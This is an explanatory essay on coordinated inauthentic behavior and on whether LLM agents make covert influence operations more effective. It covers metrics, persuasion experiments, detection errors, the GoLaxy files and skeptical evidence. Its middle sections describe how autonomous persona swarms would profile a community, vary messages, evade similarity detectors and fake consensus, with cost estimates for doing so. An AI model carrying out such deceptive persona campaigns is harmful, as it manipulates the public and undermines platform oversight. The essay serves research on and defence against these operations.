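# How LLM persuasion changes coordinated inauthentic behavior and its detection

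## Coordinated inauthentic behavior and how its reach and effect are measured

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is the use of fake accounts, run together, to mislead people about who is speaking and how many others agree. It is a standard tool of influence operations, organized efforts to shift opinion or behavior while hiding who is behind them. Governments, political operators, and advertising firms that sell the service all run such operations. Until a few years ago, people had to write nearly everything the fake accounts posted. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write and converse, can now word each post differently and argue with many people at once. Researchers disagree about whether this makes covert operations more effective and whether the usual ways of exposing them still work. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount arises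 because researchers measure different things.

### The term and the dispute over it

Facebook, now Meta, popularized the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior." Its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), explained it in a video at the end of a year of removals, one of which took down 559 Pages and 251 accounts. In *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, François and douek trace the platforms' habit of publishing what they remove to the heavy pressure they faced over Russian interference in the 2016 US election. These takedown disclosures are still the main public record of real operations. By May 2021 Facebook had reported more than 150 campaigns in more than 50 countries, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

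Facebook chose to judge these campaigns by their behavior rather than their content. Gleicher (2019) wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what they post isn't provably false and would be ordinary political speech if real supporters shared it. The violation is hiding who is behind the posts or faking their popularity. Facebook's *May 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) defined influence operations as organized attempts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at their core. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, covers sophisticated networks built on false identities whose operators try to evade detection or look authentic. It no longer requires that the operators mainly aim to manipulate public debate. Under this wording, one person with many accounts is enough, which matters once software can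 write the posts.

Neither coordination nor inauthenticity is enough to identify wrongdoing. Genuine movements often coordinate. In 2020, fans of Korean pop music flooded the hashtag #whitelivesmatter with music videos to drown out far-right posts, and Coda Story reported claims that they had also organized hundreds of thousands of ticket requests for a Trump rally in Tulsa. These were real people acting together, though if the claims are true, they were also deceiving someone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as independent, since activists can coordinate honestly and a troll with one fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, says that some inauthentic coordination is harmless and that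 harm depends partly on who is judging it.

Rules against coordinated inauthentic behavior are harder to apply when the accounts are real. In 2021 Facebook removed a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions, whose members used authentic and duplicate accounts to spread health misinformation and incitement. The existing rule didn't fit, so the company acted under a new one, which Gleicher (2021), in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, called "coordinated social harm". In 2020 Facebook and Twitter had acted against accounts associated with Turning Point Action, a conservative group in the US, after The Washington Post revealed that the group was directing their posts. That case prompted WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic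 Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), said that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree" and that all sorts of actors will exploit the ambiguity.

Some researchers would drop the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* contends that it confuses inauthenticity with the intent to manipulate, and proposes a definition based on intent. Intent is probably closer to what people object to, but outsiders can't observe it, whereas they can sometimes show that an account is fake. The most useful sense of the term for judging what LLMs change is the narrow one, in which accounts under false identities act together to mislead others about who they are and how many they are. Evidence that accounts coordinate doesn't show that they are fake, and Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) warn in *Navigating Coordination and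 Inauthentic Behaviour* that enforcement which ignores this can silence activists.

### A human-run operation

Before LLMs, much of the work of coordinated inauthentic behavior was clerical. In its May 2020 report, Facebook described an operation it traced to Ureputation, a Tunisian public relations firm. The operators ran 182 Facebook accounts, 209 Instagram accounts and 446 Pages aimed at French-speaking Africa. They posed as locals, liked their own posts, and managed Pages presented as independent news outlets.

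A network that Twitter linked to the Chinese government in 2019 was cruder. In a Carnegie Endowment essay collection (2022), Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes how a small team analyzed its 940 accounts and 3.6 million tweets. Some of the accounts had been advertising Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The accounts listed locations all over the world, but their posting times matched working hours in Beijing. The team suspected that a contractor had bought them second-hand. Another pro-Chinese network, Spamouflage, released a video in November 2020 with a headline missing most of its spaces. A cluster of Twitter accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures then tweeted the video and retweeted one another's posts.

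People had to invent those personas (fake accounts presented as real, independent people), write or copy their posts, translate them and answer replies. An LLM can do all of that. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that personalized content would become cheaper to produce and that operators might hold one-on-one conversations in real time. It also expected operations to become harder to discover, because a model writes new text each time, whereas an employee may paste old text. Better writing helps less with buying aged accounts and getting strangers to follow them.

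### Output, reach and effect

Output is what an operation produces, such as accounts, posts, articles and replies. Reach is the number of real people outside the operation who see any of it. Effect is the change in what those people think or do, compared with what they would have thought or done anyway. Writers on the subject often confuse the three, and inconsistent terms add to the confusion. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* found that different frameworks discuss "impact" under several names, including "effect" and "effectiveness".

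LLMs increase the amount of content an operation can produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Anthropic's model Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 commenting accounts promoted the articles. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement from real readers. Anthropic also says it stopped the operation early, which may partly explain the low engagement.

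Large reach is not necessarily evidence of a large effect. Appel and colleagues (2026), as summarized in the research overview *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, found that deceptive networks identified by Meta reached 37 million US Facebook users in 2020. Three networks accounted for roughly 80 percent of that reach, and most of the spread came from people outside the networks resharing the posts. The users who saw the posts were not a random sample of Facebook users, and once the researchers controlled for their prior characteristics, exposure was no longer associated with how well they told true claims from false ones.

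Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) base their argument in *Maps Without Destinations?* on the gap between reach and effect. They write that views, shares and account counts describe the information environment, and that a view count measures only potential access to a message. They count a change in behavior as influence only if it is measured against a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same population would have done without the operation. This standard is stricter than that of most persuasion research, where a typical experiment records how strongly people agree with a statement on a questionnaire.

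### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely know what would have happened without an operation. They have posts and some idea of who shared them. Ben Nimmo, a longtime investigator of influence operations, devised a scale for use with such limited evidence. He introduced it in *The Breakout Scale* and expanded it in his essay for the Carnegie Endowment collection. An operation's place on the scale depends on how many communities see its content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and the public statements of celebrities.

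| Category | Condition | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots post a single message and retweet each other, and nobody else joins in |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
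| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela picked up its posts |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | The Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in a 2017 article |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiled leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
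| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a concrete effect in policy, diplomacy or the real world | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had staged |

A big following doesn't raise the score, so a partisan Facebook page with thousands of devoted readers stays at One if nobody else shares its posts. The score of a long operation can also change over time. Spamouflage usually scored Two, but rose to Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo suggests rating such campaigns moment by moment.

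He says explicitly that the scale estimates potential impact, using evidence that investigators can see while an operation is still running. An operation has failed if nobody sees it, but being seen doesn't prove that it changed anything. Anthropic rated the French agency's network at Two, which describes where its articles went.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but misses those that work by building relationships or joining a community. This objection seems right, and LLMs make the problem worse. If a set of persona accounts held ten thousand private conversations inside one community on one platform, Nimmo's rules would place the operation in Category One, no matter how many minds the conversations changed.

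### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure effect with experiments that randomly assign people to a treatment, such as a conversation with an LLM that argues for a policy, or to a control group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. A later difference in attitude larger than chance would produce is therefore due to the treatment. Observational data on Facebook users can't guarantee this because the groups being compared may have differed from the start.

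The measured effect of a persuasive model depends on what the control group does. If that group does nothing, the difference includes any effect of spending time in a chat window and guessing what the researcher wants to hear. An active control removes much of this by giving the control group a similar task, such as talking to the same model about an unrelated topic. Some studies instead compare the model with another form of persuasion, such as a written article or a human debater. The result is then the difference between the two effects, which can be close to zero even when both persuaded people.

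Researchers report the persuasion effect in percentage points or in standard deviations. If 40 percent of the control group and 44 percent of the treated group support a policy, the effect is 4 percentage points. Many studies ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and also call a 4-point rise in the average "4 percentage points". That rise could come from everyone shifting slightly or a few people shifting a lot, so it doesn't necessarily mean that 4 in 100 people switched sides. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a 4-point rise is 0.16 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

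Then there is the question of who actually got the treatment. Say a researcher assigns 1,000 people to receive a message from a persona account, and 200 of them reply and have the conversation. The average attitude among all 1,000 ends up 1 point above the control group. That 1 point is the effect of being assigned to the treatment. The effect of receiving it is larger:

effect of receiving = effect of being assigned ÷ share who received = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 points

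The division is valid only if nobody in the control group had the conversation and the message had no effect on the 800 who ignored it. Comparing the 200 talkers directly with the control group would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who answer strangers online differ from people who don't. In a paid survey, almost everyone assigned to a conversation finishes it, so the two figures are nearly equal. An operator on the open internet gets an effect closer to the 1 than the 5.

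Field experiments on older forms of political contact give some sense of how large the effects of persuasion are. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2012) on 61 million Facebook users, in which messages involving users' friends influenced whether people actually voted. They also cite Kalla and Broockman's (2018) review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect close to zero on candidate choice in US general elections. The two results don't conflict, because getting people to vote is a different task from changing whom they vote for.

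### Detection errors

A false positive is a genuine account that a detector flags as part of an operation. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation. Recall is the share of an operation's accounts that the detector flags.

A detector can have high recall but low precision when fake accounts are rare. If 1,000 of a million accounts belong to an operation, a detector that catches 900 of them has 90 percent recall. But if it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine accounts, it produces 9,990 false positives, and its precision is about 8 percent. Most of the accounts removed on this basis would belong to real people. In their introduction to the Carnegie collection, Dean Jackson and Victoria Smith warn of this kind of mistake, which silences authentic users and has political consequences.

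Recall is harder to trust because nobody has a full list of the fake accounts on a platform. Researchers usually test detectors against accounts that a platform has already exposed, which leaves out every operation the platform missed. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* notes that the available data come overwhelmingly from Twitter, with Meta and Reddit far behind. High recall on these data therefore shows mainly that a detector can find the kinds of operations Twitter caught in the past.

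## The view that conversational agents transform covert influence

An employee of an influence operation can argue with only a few strangers online at a time, so these operations mostly post content and hope that people share it. Some researchers think that LLM agents, which can take actions such as posting as well as write text, remove this limit. They expect that one operator will be able to hold patient, individual conversations with many thousands of people, through personas that remember each person and seem unrelated to one another.

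### The 2023 forecast

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Josh Goldstein and his coauthors expected language models to change who runs influence operations, how those operations behave, and what they publish.

Cheaper text would let more groups run influence operations and would favor firms that sell them. AI providers would struggle to screen out these firms because marketing agencies also have legitimate uses for a model. The French agency with about 70 fake news sites fits this description.

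The forecast for behavior included one-on-one chat and articles rewritten for each combination of reader demographics. The chat prediction was a guess, since the models of 2022 could rarely sustain a long dialogue. But there were hints that people would reply to a machine. In one field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, an early LLM. The legislators replied slightly less often to GPT-3 on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others.

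Goldstein and his coauthors expected language models to help operators avoid the content mistakes that had exposed earlier operations. Russian military intelligence once ran a fake news outlet called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists began plagiarizing one another. An editor who had received a submission noticed and started investigating. Other Russian operators then hired unwitting freelancers instead, and some of the freelancers investigated their employers. Both operations were exposed because they lacked writers of their own, and a model can now write the articles in seconds.

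According to the forecast, however, models that can do more than write short posts may add little if most operations work by flooding people with short posts.

### How a swarm would work

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they say, adapt in real time, work across platforms, and need little human oversight. They write that "a single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas."

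An operation trying to get a coastal town to reject a wind farm could start by having its agents read the town's online groups to learn who listens to whom and what each group cares about. If they find birdwatchers, fishing families, and people angry about taxes, the operation can create personas to suit each group. One persona might be a retired fisherman. The agent running the persona keeps a record of everything he has said, so if he complains about a bad knee in March, he still has one in June. He may discuss bait for months before he mentions turbines.

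A central program sets the goal and periodically checks in with the agents, but each agent decides how to answer the person it is talking to. The fisherman and a birdwatching persona can make different arguments against the wind farm, use different slang and photographs, and post at different hours. Schroeder and colleagues expect this variety to defeat many older detectors, which look for accounts that behave too much alike. Researchers can test this claim in simulated networks of agents.

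The agents also learn from the replies. If one opening line gets more answers than another, the whole swarm can switch to it within minutes. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of these small experiments, running faster than any human team could run them. But the operator sees only replies and likes, not whether anyone changed their mind, so a swarm that optimizes for replies might just become very good at starting arguments.

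Finally, the personas can run around the clock and stay active after a campaign ends. Schroeder and colleagues think agents embedded in a community for years could shift its language and sense of identity as well as its opinions on particular issues. This is the most speculative part of their argument.

### Synthetic consensus

Together, many persona accounts could create synthetic consensus, the false impression that a view is widely and independently held. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to believe than on evidence, so a swarm that plants the same view in many separate groups can create "a mirage of bipartisan grassroot consensus."

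Agreement is much stronger evidence when people reach their views independently. Suppose you think a neighbor is 1.5 times as likely to back a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten neighbors independently back it, your odds that it is true should rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But if one operator runs all ten accounts and would have made them back the claim whether or not it was true, your odds shouldn't change at all. Someone who can't tell these cases apart will make a large error even if they reason sensibly.

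Simple bots already tried to make it look as if many people agreed by repeating a message. LLM agents posing as ten neighbors can also give ten different reasons and answer questions about them. Whether several agents persuade better than one needs to be tested in experiments. The expected advantage assumes that people treat online strangers as independent witnesses, and many people may already discount what such strangers say.

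### How much of this exists

Schroeder and colleagues contrast swarms with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization whose staff ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election. On Twitter, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper treats this as an example of the cost of human labor and how slowly people revise their tactics, while noting that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. The figures are also consistent with the agency having reached too few people for better writing to have helped.

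They present the harms as conditional, and a later paper with a mostly different set of authors is more cautious still. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, say there is no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They describe a ladder of four levels:

1. People use models to write, translate or vary messages.
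2. People direct a network of personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

Neither a large volume of AI-written posts nor a set of accounts reposting central messages on a schedule counts as a swarm. The 2026 paper predicts that mixed operations will come first, in which people supply local knowledge, judgment and credible accounts, and models supply volume. It also notes that models are weaker in many African languages, which would hamper both swarms and automated moderation in those languages.

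Some people want their own governments to build such systems. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke argues that the United States should use agents in information operations abroad, with humans in control at several points. He thinks that choosing whom to reach and when matters as much as choosing what to say, and that agents can help by finding influential sources in a foreign country and flagging sudden shifts in what people there discuss. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

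### The economics of conversation

The best argument for expecting swarms is that conversation used to be expensive. The 2023 forecast includes a simple cost model for ordinary posts. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and *r* the number of model-written posts a person can review in an hour. Let *c* be the model's cost per post and *p* the share of its posts that are usable. Then:

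cost per human-written post = *w* ÷ *h*

cost per usable model-written post = (*c* + *w* ÷ *r*) ÷ *p*

When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper if *r* ÷ *h* is greater than 1 ÷ *p*. For example, if one post in five is usable, the model is cheaper when reviewing is more than five times as fast as writing.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, built a fuller version. He found that a model saves money once about 25 percent of its output is usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70 percent. These figures roughly fit the formula. Breaking even at 25 percent implies that people review text about four times as fast as they write it, so even a perfect model could save at most 75 percent if people still had to review all its output. Musser also found that monitoring by AI providers does little to raise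 a propagandist's costs when open-source models are available.

Conversation widens the cost gap between human operators and language models. The following example estimates the cost of 100,000 conversations in which a persona answers ten messages from its target. Every figure in the table is an assumption, including the wage and the model price.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Staff time to read a message and write a reply | 3 minutes |
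| Staff wage | $10 an hour |
| Length of each message, on both sides | 150 tokens (about 110 words) |
| Instructions and persona profile, which the model rereads before each reply | 1,000 tokens |
| Model price | $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written |

The staff must write a million replies, which takes 50,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 25 people. This costs $500,000, or $5 per conversation.

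The model rereads the whole conversation before each reply, so the amount it reads grows as the conversation goes on:

tokens read = 10 × 1,000 + 150 × (1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19) = 25,000

tokens written = 10 × 150 = 1,500

At the assumed prices, a conversation costs $0.025 for reading and $0.0075 for writing, or about 3 cents in total. All 100,000 conversations cost $3,250. If the model were ten times as expensive, perhaps because it reasons at length before answering, they would cost $32,500, still less than 7 percent of the wages.

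Human review affects the savings more than the model's price does. If someone spends 30 seconds checking each reply before it is posted, the checking takes about 8,300 hours and costs about $83,000. The operation still saves 83 percent, but it needs four full-time reviewers, and its personas can reply only when a reviewer is free. To save much more, the operator has to let the agents post without review and accept that some personas will say something absurd in public.

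None of this is the price of a whole campaign, a caveat the 2026 swarm paper also makes about experiments that produced cheap political content on ordinary computers. The example leaves out the cost of buying accounts and replacing the ones that platforms remove. It also assumes that 100,000 people will exchange ten messages with a stranger. It doesn't estimate how much a conversation changes their views, which persuasion experiments measure separately.

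### The GoLaxy documents

The best-known evidence that anyone is trying to build such a system comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of the company's internal files. He and Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, have since made the files public in an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

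An August 2025 New York Times article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that GoLaxy "privately claims" it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. GoLaxy's product is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a pitch for GoPro that GoLaxy apparently prepared for the academy's leaders. The system would track political events and the stance of major accounts, then pick out targets. GoLaxy claimed to have narrowed 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to about 3,000 key actors.

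The profiling is the best-supported part, because the files contain some of the results. Taipei Times (2026) reports a database of Taiwanese political figures, including President William Lai, with their party affiliations, job histories, birthplaces and religion. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, GoLaxy also profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. However, much of the Taiwanese material could be found in a public biography, and such details are far from enough to show what would change a politician's mind.

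The evidence for the personas is weaker. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write that GoLaxy uses its profiles to "engage and manipulate targets through adaptable AI personas." But Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese firms that monitor and manipulate public opinion, reports that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files are at an early stage of development and don't yet appear to run sophisticated campaigns. Companies have an incentive to describe prototypes as finished products when they pitch to patrons. Ohlberg adds that fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly in testing and that most systems in the industry still depend on human operators.

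The AI Incident Database's entry on GoLaxy, *インシデント 1169* ("Incident 1169"), lists three allegations of actual use: tracking Hong Kong Twitter accounts in 2020, spreading praise for China's "zero-COVID" policy through suspected fake Facebook accounts in 2022 and 2023, and advising on messages against Taiwan's ruling party in late 2023. Axios names DeepSeek's reasoning model among the tools behind GoLaxy's personas, but DeepSeek released that model only in January 2025. So even if the allegations are true, they don't show that personas running on that model took part.

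GoLaxy denies being affiliated with any government agency or providing technical support for Beijing's activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). The denial is hard to reconcile with Ohlberg's finding that the company publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. Goldstein also told The Record that a section on government relationships disappeared from GoLaxy's website after the Times asked for comment. The claim that GoLaxy has state ties is therefore more credible than the claim that it has a persona army.

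Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese nonprofit, looked for AI personas of this kind before Taiwan's local elections in November 2026. webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) says they found suspicious accounts that had posted about food, animals and celebrities before introducing support for unification with China. Some had spent months building an audience with AI-generated images, showing the patience that Schroeder and colleagues predicted. But some accounts posted on a business-hours schedule, which suggests human operators, and the researchers found no evidence of the individually targeted messaging that GoLaxy had explored. The report doesn't link the accounts to GoLaxy. The accounts look like level two on the 2026 paper's ladder.

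### What the view predicts

If conversational agents are transforming covert influence, operations should shift from posting to replying, with long exchanges making up a growing share of what their accounts write. Personas should have consistent histories that begin well before any political message, and their activity should extend beyond one time zone's office hours. When a new argument works for one persona, versions of it should soon appear among others with no visible connection to the first. Small groups and hired firms should also be running operations that once required a state's paid staff.

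The view also predicts that people who talk to the personas will change their opinions more than people who only see propaganda posts, and that enough people will talk to them for the change to matter. This prediction matters most, because an operation could meet all the others at very low cost and still be ignored.

The view is hard to test because a good swarm would be hard to see, so its supporters can explain a lack of exposed swarms by saying that the swarms are hiding. That explanation is weaker for operations that rent their models, because the AI provider can see the requests. If a swarm is using its model, a provider should find instructions to maintain hundreds of personas, records of what each target said, and requests for a better reply to someone who isn't convinced. If providers look carefully and keep finding mainly bulk articles and translations, that would count strongly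 against the view, at least for operators who don't run their own models.

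## The view that finding an audience remains the limit

Many people who investigate real influence operations expect much less from language models. They accept that models make text cheaper to produce, but they argue that operations already had enough text. In their view, operations fail because few real people see the posts, fewer trust an unknown account, and hardly anyone replies. Models may also make conversations cheaper to run, but an operator still has to find people willing to have them.

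### Production and persuasion

Renée DiResta analyzed networks that platforms had taken down when she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. She writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Her example is six networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. Twitter linked three of them to China and three to Iran. They produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of those, or 84 percent, got no likes. Some people may have read those tweets without liking them, and one Iranian network got some pickup. But an operator whose tweets get so little response gains little from a tool that writes more of them.

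DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but whether the campaigns influence public opinion is a separate question.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the operators of DCWeekly, a Russia-linked propaganda site, adopted AI. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled while the articles stayed about as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Doubling output would double the site's influence only if the extra articles also found extra readers.

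LLMs may make it harder for propagandists to find an audience, because people have limited time to read and everyone else has the same tools. If advertisers, politicians and hobbyists all post ten times as much and people read no more than before, the average post gets a tenth of the readers.

### What Graphika found

Graphika, a company that investigates online influence, has tested the skeptics' view against nine campaigns that used AI, most of them linked to Russia or China. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report that AI let the campaigns produce more content, faster, but that the content was still poor and organic audiences were still small. They call the research community's expectations of more sophisticated and convincing operations "largely overstated."

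In these cases the operators made new content mistakes, although the 2023 forecast was that models would remove the ones that had exposed earlier operations. CopyCop, a Russian network that uses LLMs to rewrite real news, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes published articles with the prompts still in them. A network that Graphika named Falsos Amigos passed off Chinese state television stories as its own reporting, and some of its pictures still carried the broadcaster's logo.

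The report's evidence on reach is less clear. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting China, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Many people watch videos without commenting, but operators can also buy views, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 120 million were real. CopyCop's posts also drew minimal engagement, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged the operation's visibility to be very high.

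The known cases also skew toward careless operations, because one that publishes its own prompts is easier to catch than one that doesn't. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 was more polished, which makes it a useful check. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli research group whose website listed experts who had never heard of it. Their posts avoided the language errors that used to give such campaigns away, but most still got few views. Brandt concludes that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations.

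### Linvill and the data center accounts

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (2026) reports that Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 of the accounts. None had any engagement, while X's announcement got 3.2 million views. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

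The messages were reasonable enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how the operators asked ChatGPT for comments blaming data centers for higher household electricity bills, then posted them next to links to genuine news stories. Many Americans already agreed, and in a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61 percent opposed new local data centers.

However, this case is weaker evidence about persuasion than it looks. X suspended each account after only two or three posts, and Linvill thinks this was probably before the accounts could gather a following. The campaign may have failed more because X detected it early than because users weren't interested.

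Reports of such campaigns often infer impact from effort. Alethea, a threat intelligence firm, documented foreign accounts and state media amplifying opposition to data centers. It warned that this activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition" if nobody stopped it. But *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that when asked about impact, the company said its analysis "does not attempt to measure" it. Most of the material was American journalism that foreign accounts had reposted or repackaged.

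Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, said on a Lawfare podcast that collective fear of influence operations helps explain why so many governments and contractors run them. He called this a "weird constructivist feedback loop." Meta, which has an interest in the conclusion, reviewed the 2024 elections and called any impact from AI "modest and limited in scope."

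### The studies of the Internet Research Agency

The skeptics' best quantitative evidence predates LLMs. Two research teams studied Russia's Internet Research Agency by linking surveys of Twitter users to what those users did or could see on the site.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues followed 1,496 US Twitter users through the 2016 election (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023). A polling firm surveyed the users in April and again just before the vote, then asked afterward how they had voted. The researchers collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these users followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched for posts from accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign governments. In this study, "exposure" means that a post could have appeared in a user's feed, and the data don't show whether the user read it.

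In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians. The median user's feed contained none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans' feeds contained about nine times as many as those of Democrats or independents, so the agency mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump.

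The researchers then tested whether people with more exposure changed their minds more. They compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones, which removes the influence of traits that stayed the same. The estimated relationships between exposure and issue positions were tiny, around 0.05 standard deviations. For vote choice, the model predicted a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him.

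A result close to zero may mean only that the study was too small to detect an effect. Eady and colleagues therefore used equivalence tests, which calculate how large an effect the data can rule out. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they ruled out effects above 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The data exclude large effects on attitudes but not a shift of 3 or 4 points, which a political campaign would welcome.

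In October and November 2017, Bail, Guay and colleagues surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week (*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, 2019). They used nonpublic data from Twitter to see who had interacted with 4,256 of the agency's accounts in ways such as liking a post from one, following one, or having a friend mention one. They detected no change in any of six outcomes, which covered dislike of the other party, political ideology, and which political accounts people followed. Even among people who had interacted with the agency's accounts, those accounts made up only 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

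The main comparison was between 44 people who first interacted with the agency between the two surveys and 1,106 who never did. A rough calculation shows how little such a comparison can detect:

standard error = √(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations

To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, a true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is about 0.43 standard deviations, or 11 points on the same 100-point scale. Controlling for other characteristics may help somewhat, but the study would still probably miss a realistic persuasion effect. Bail and colleagues also ran a longer analysis with 213 people in the exposed group, which lowers the threshold to about 0.21 standard deviations. That analysis measured only how liberal or conservative people called themselves, and it also detected no effect.

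The exposure counts are therefore more convincing than the estimates of attitude change. They show that the operation put few posts in front of most people and many in front of its natural supporters. Even without the survey results, large effects on the electorate would be surprising.

### What those studies couldn't detect

One percent of the 1,496 users, or 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. If the agency had radicalized three of them, the averages would barely have changed. A successful campaign aimed at a single town or online community, which is where the swarm forecast predicts agents will work, would also barely change the averages.

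Exposure was also not randomly assigned, since the agency chose its targets and users chose whom to follow. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises this as a problem for the null results. It cites a working paper in which users contacted by the agency's bots later changed how often they tweeted and in what tone, although that evidence is only correlational.

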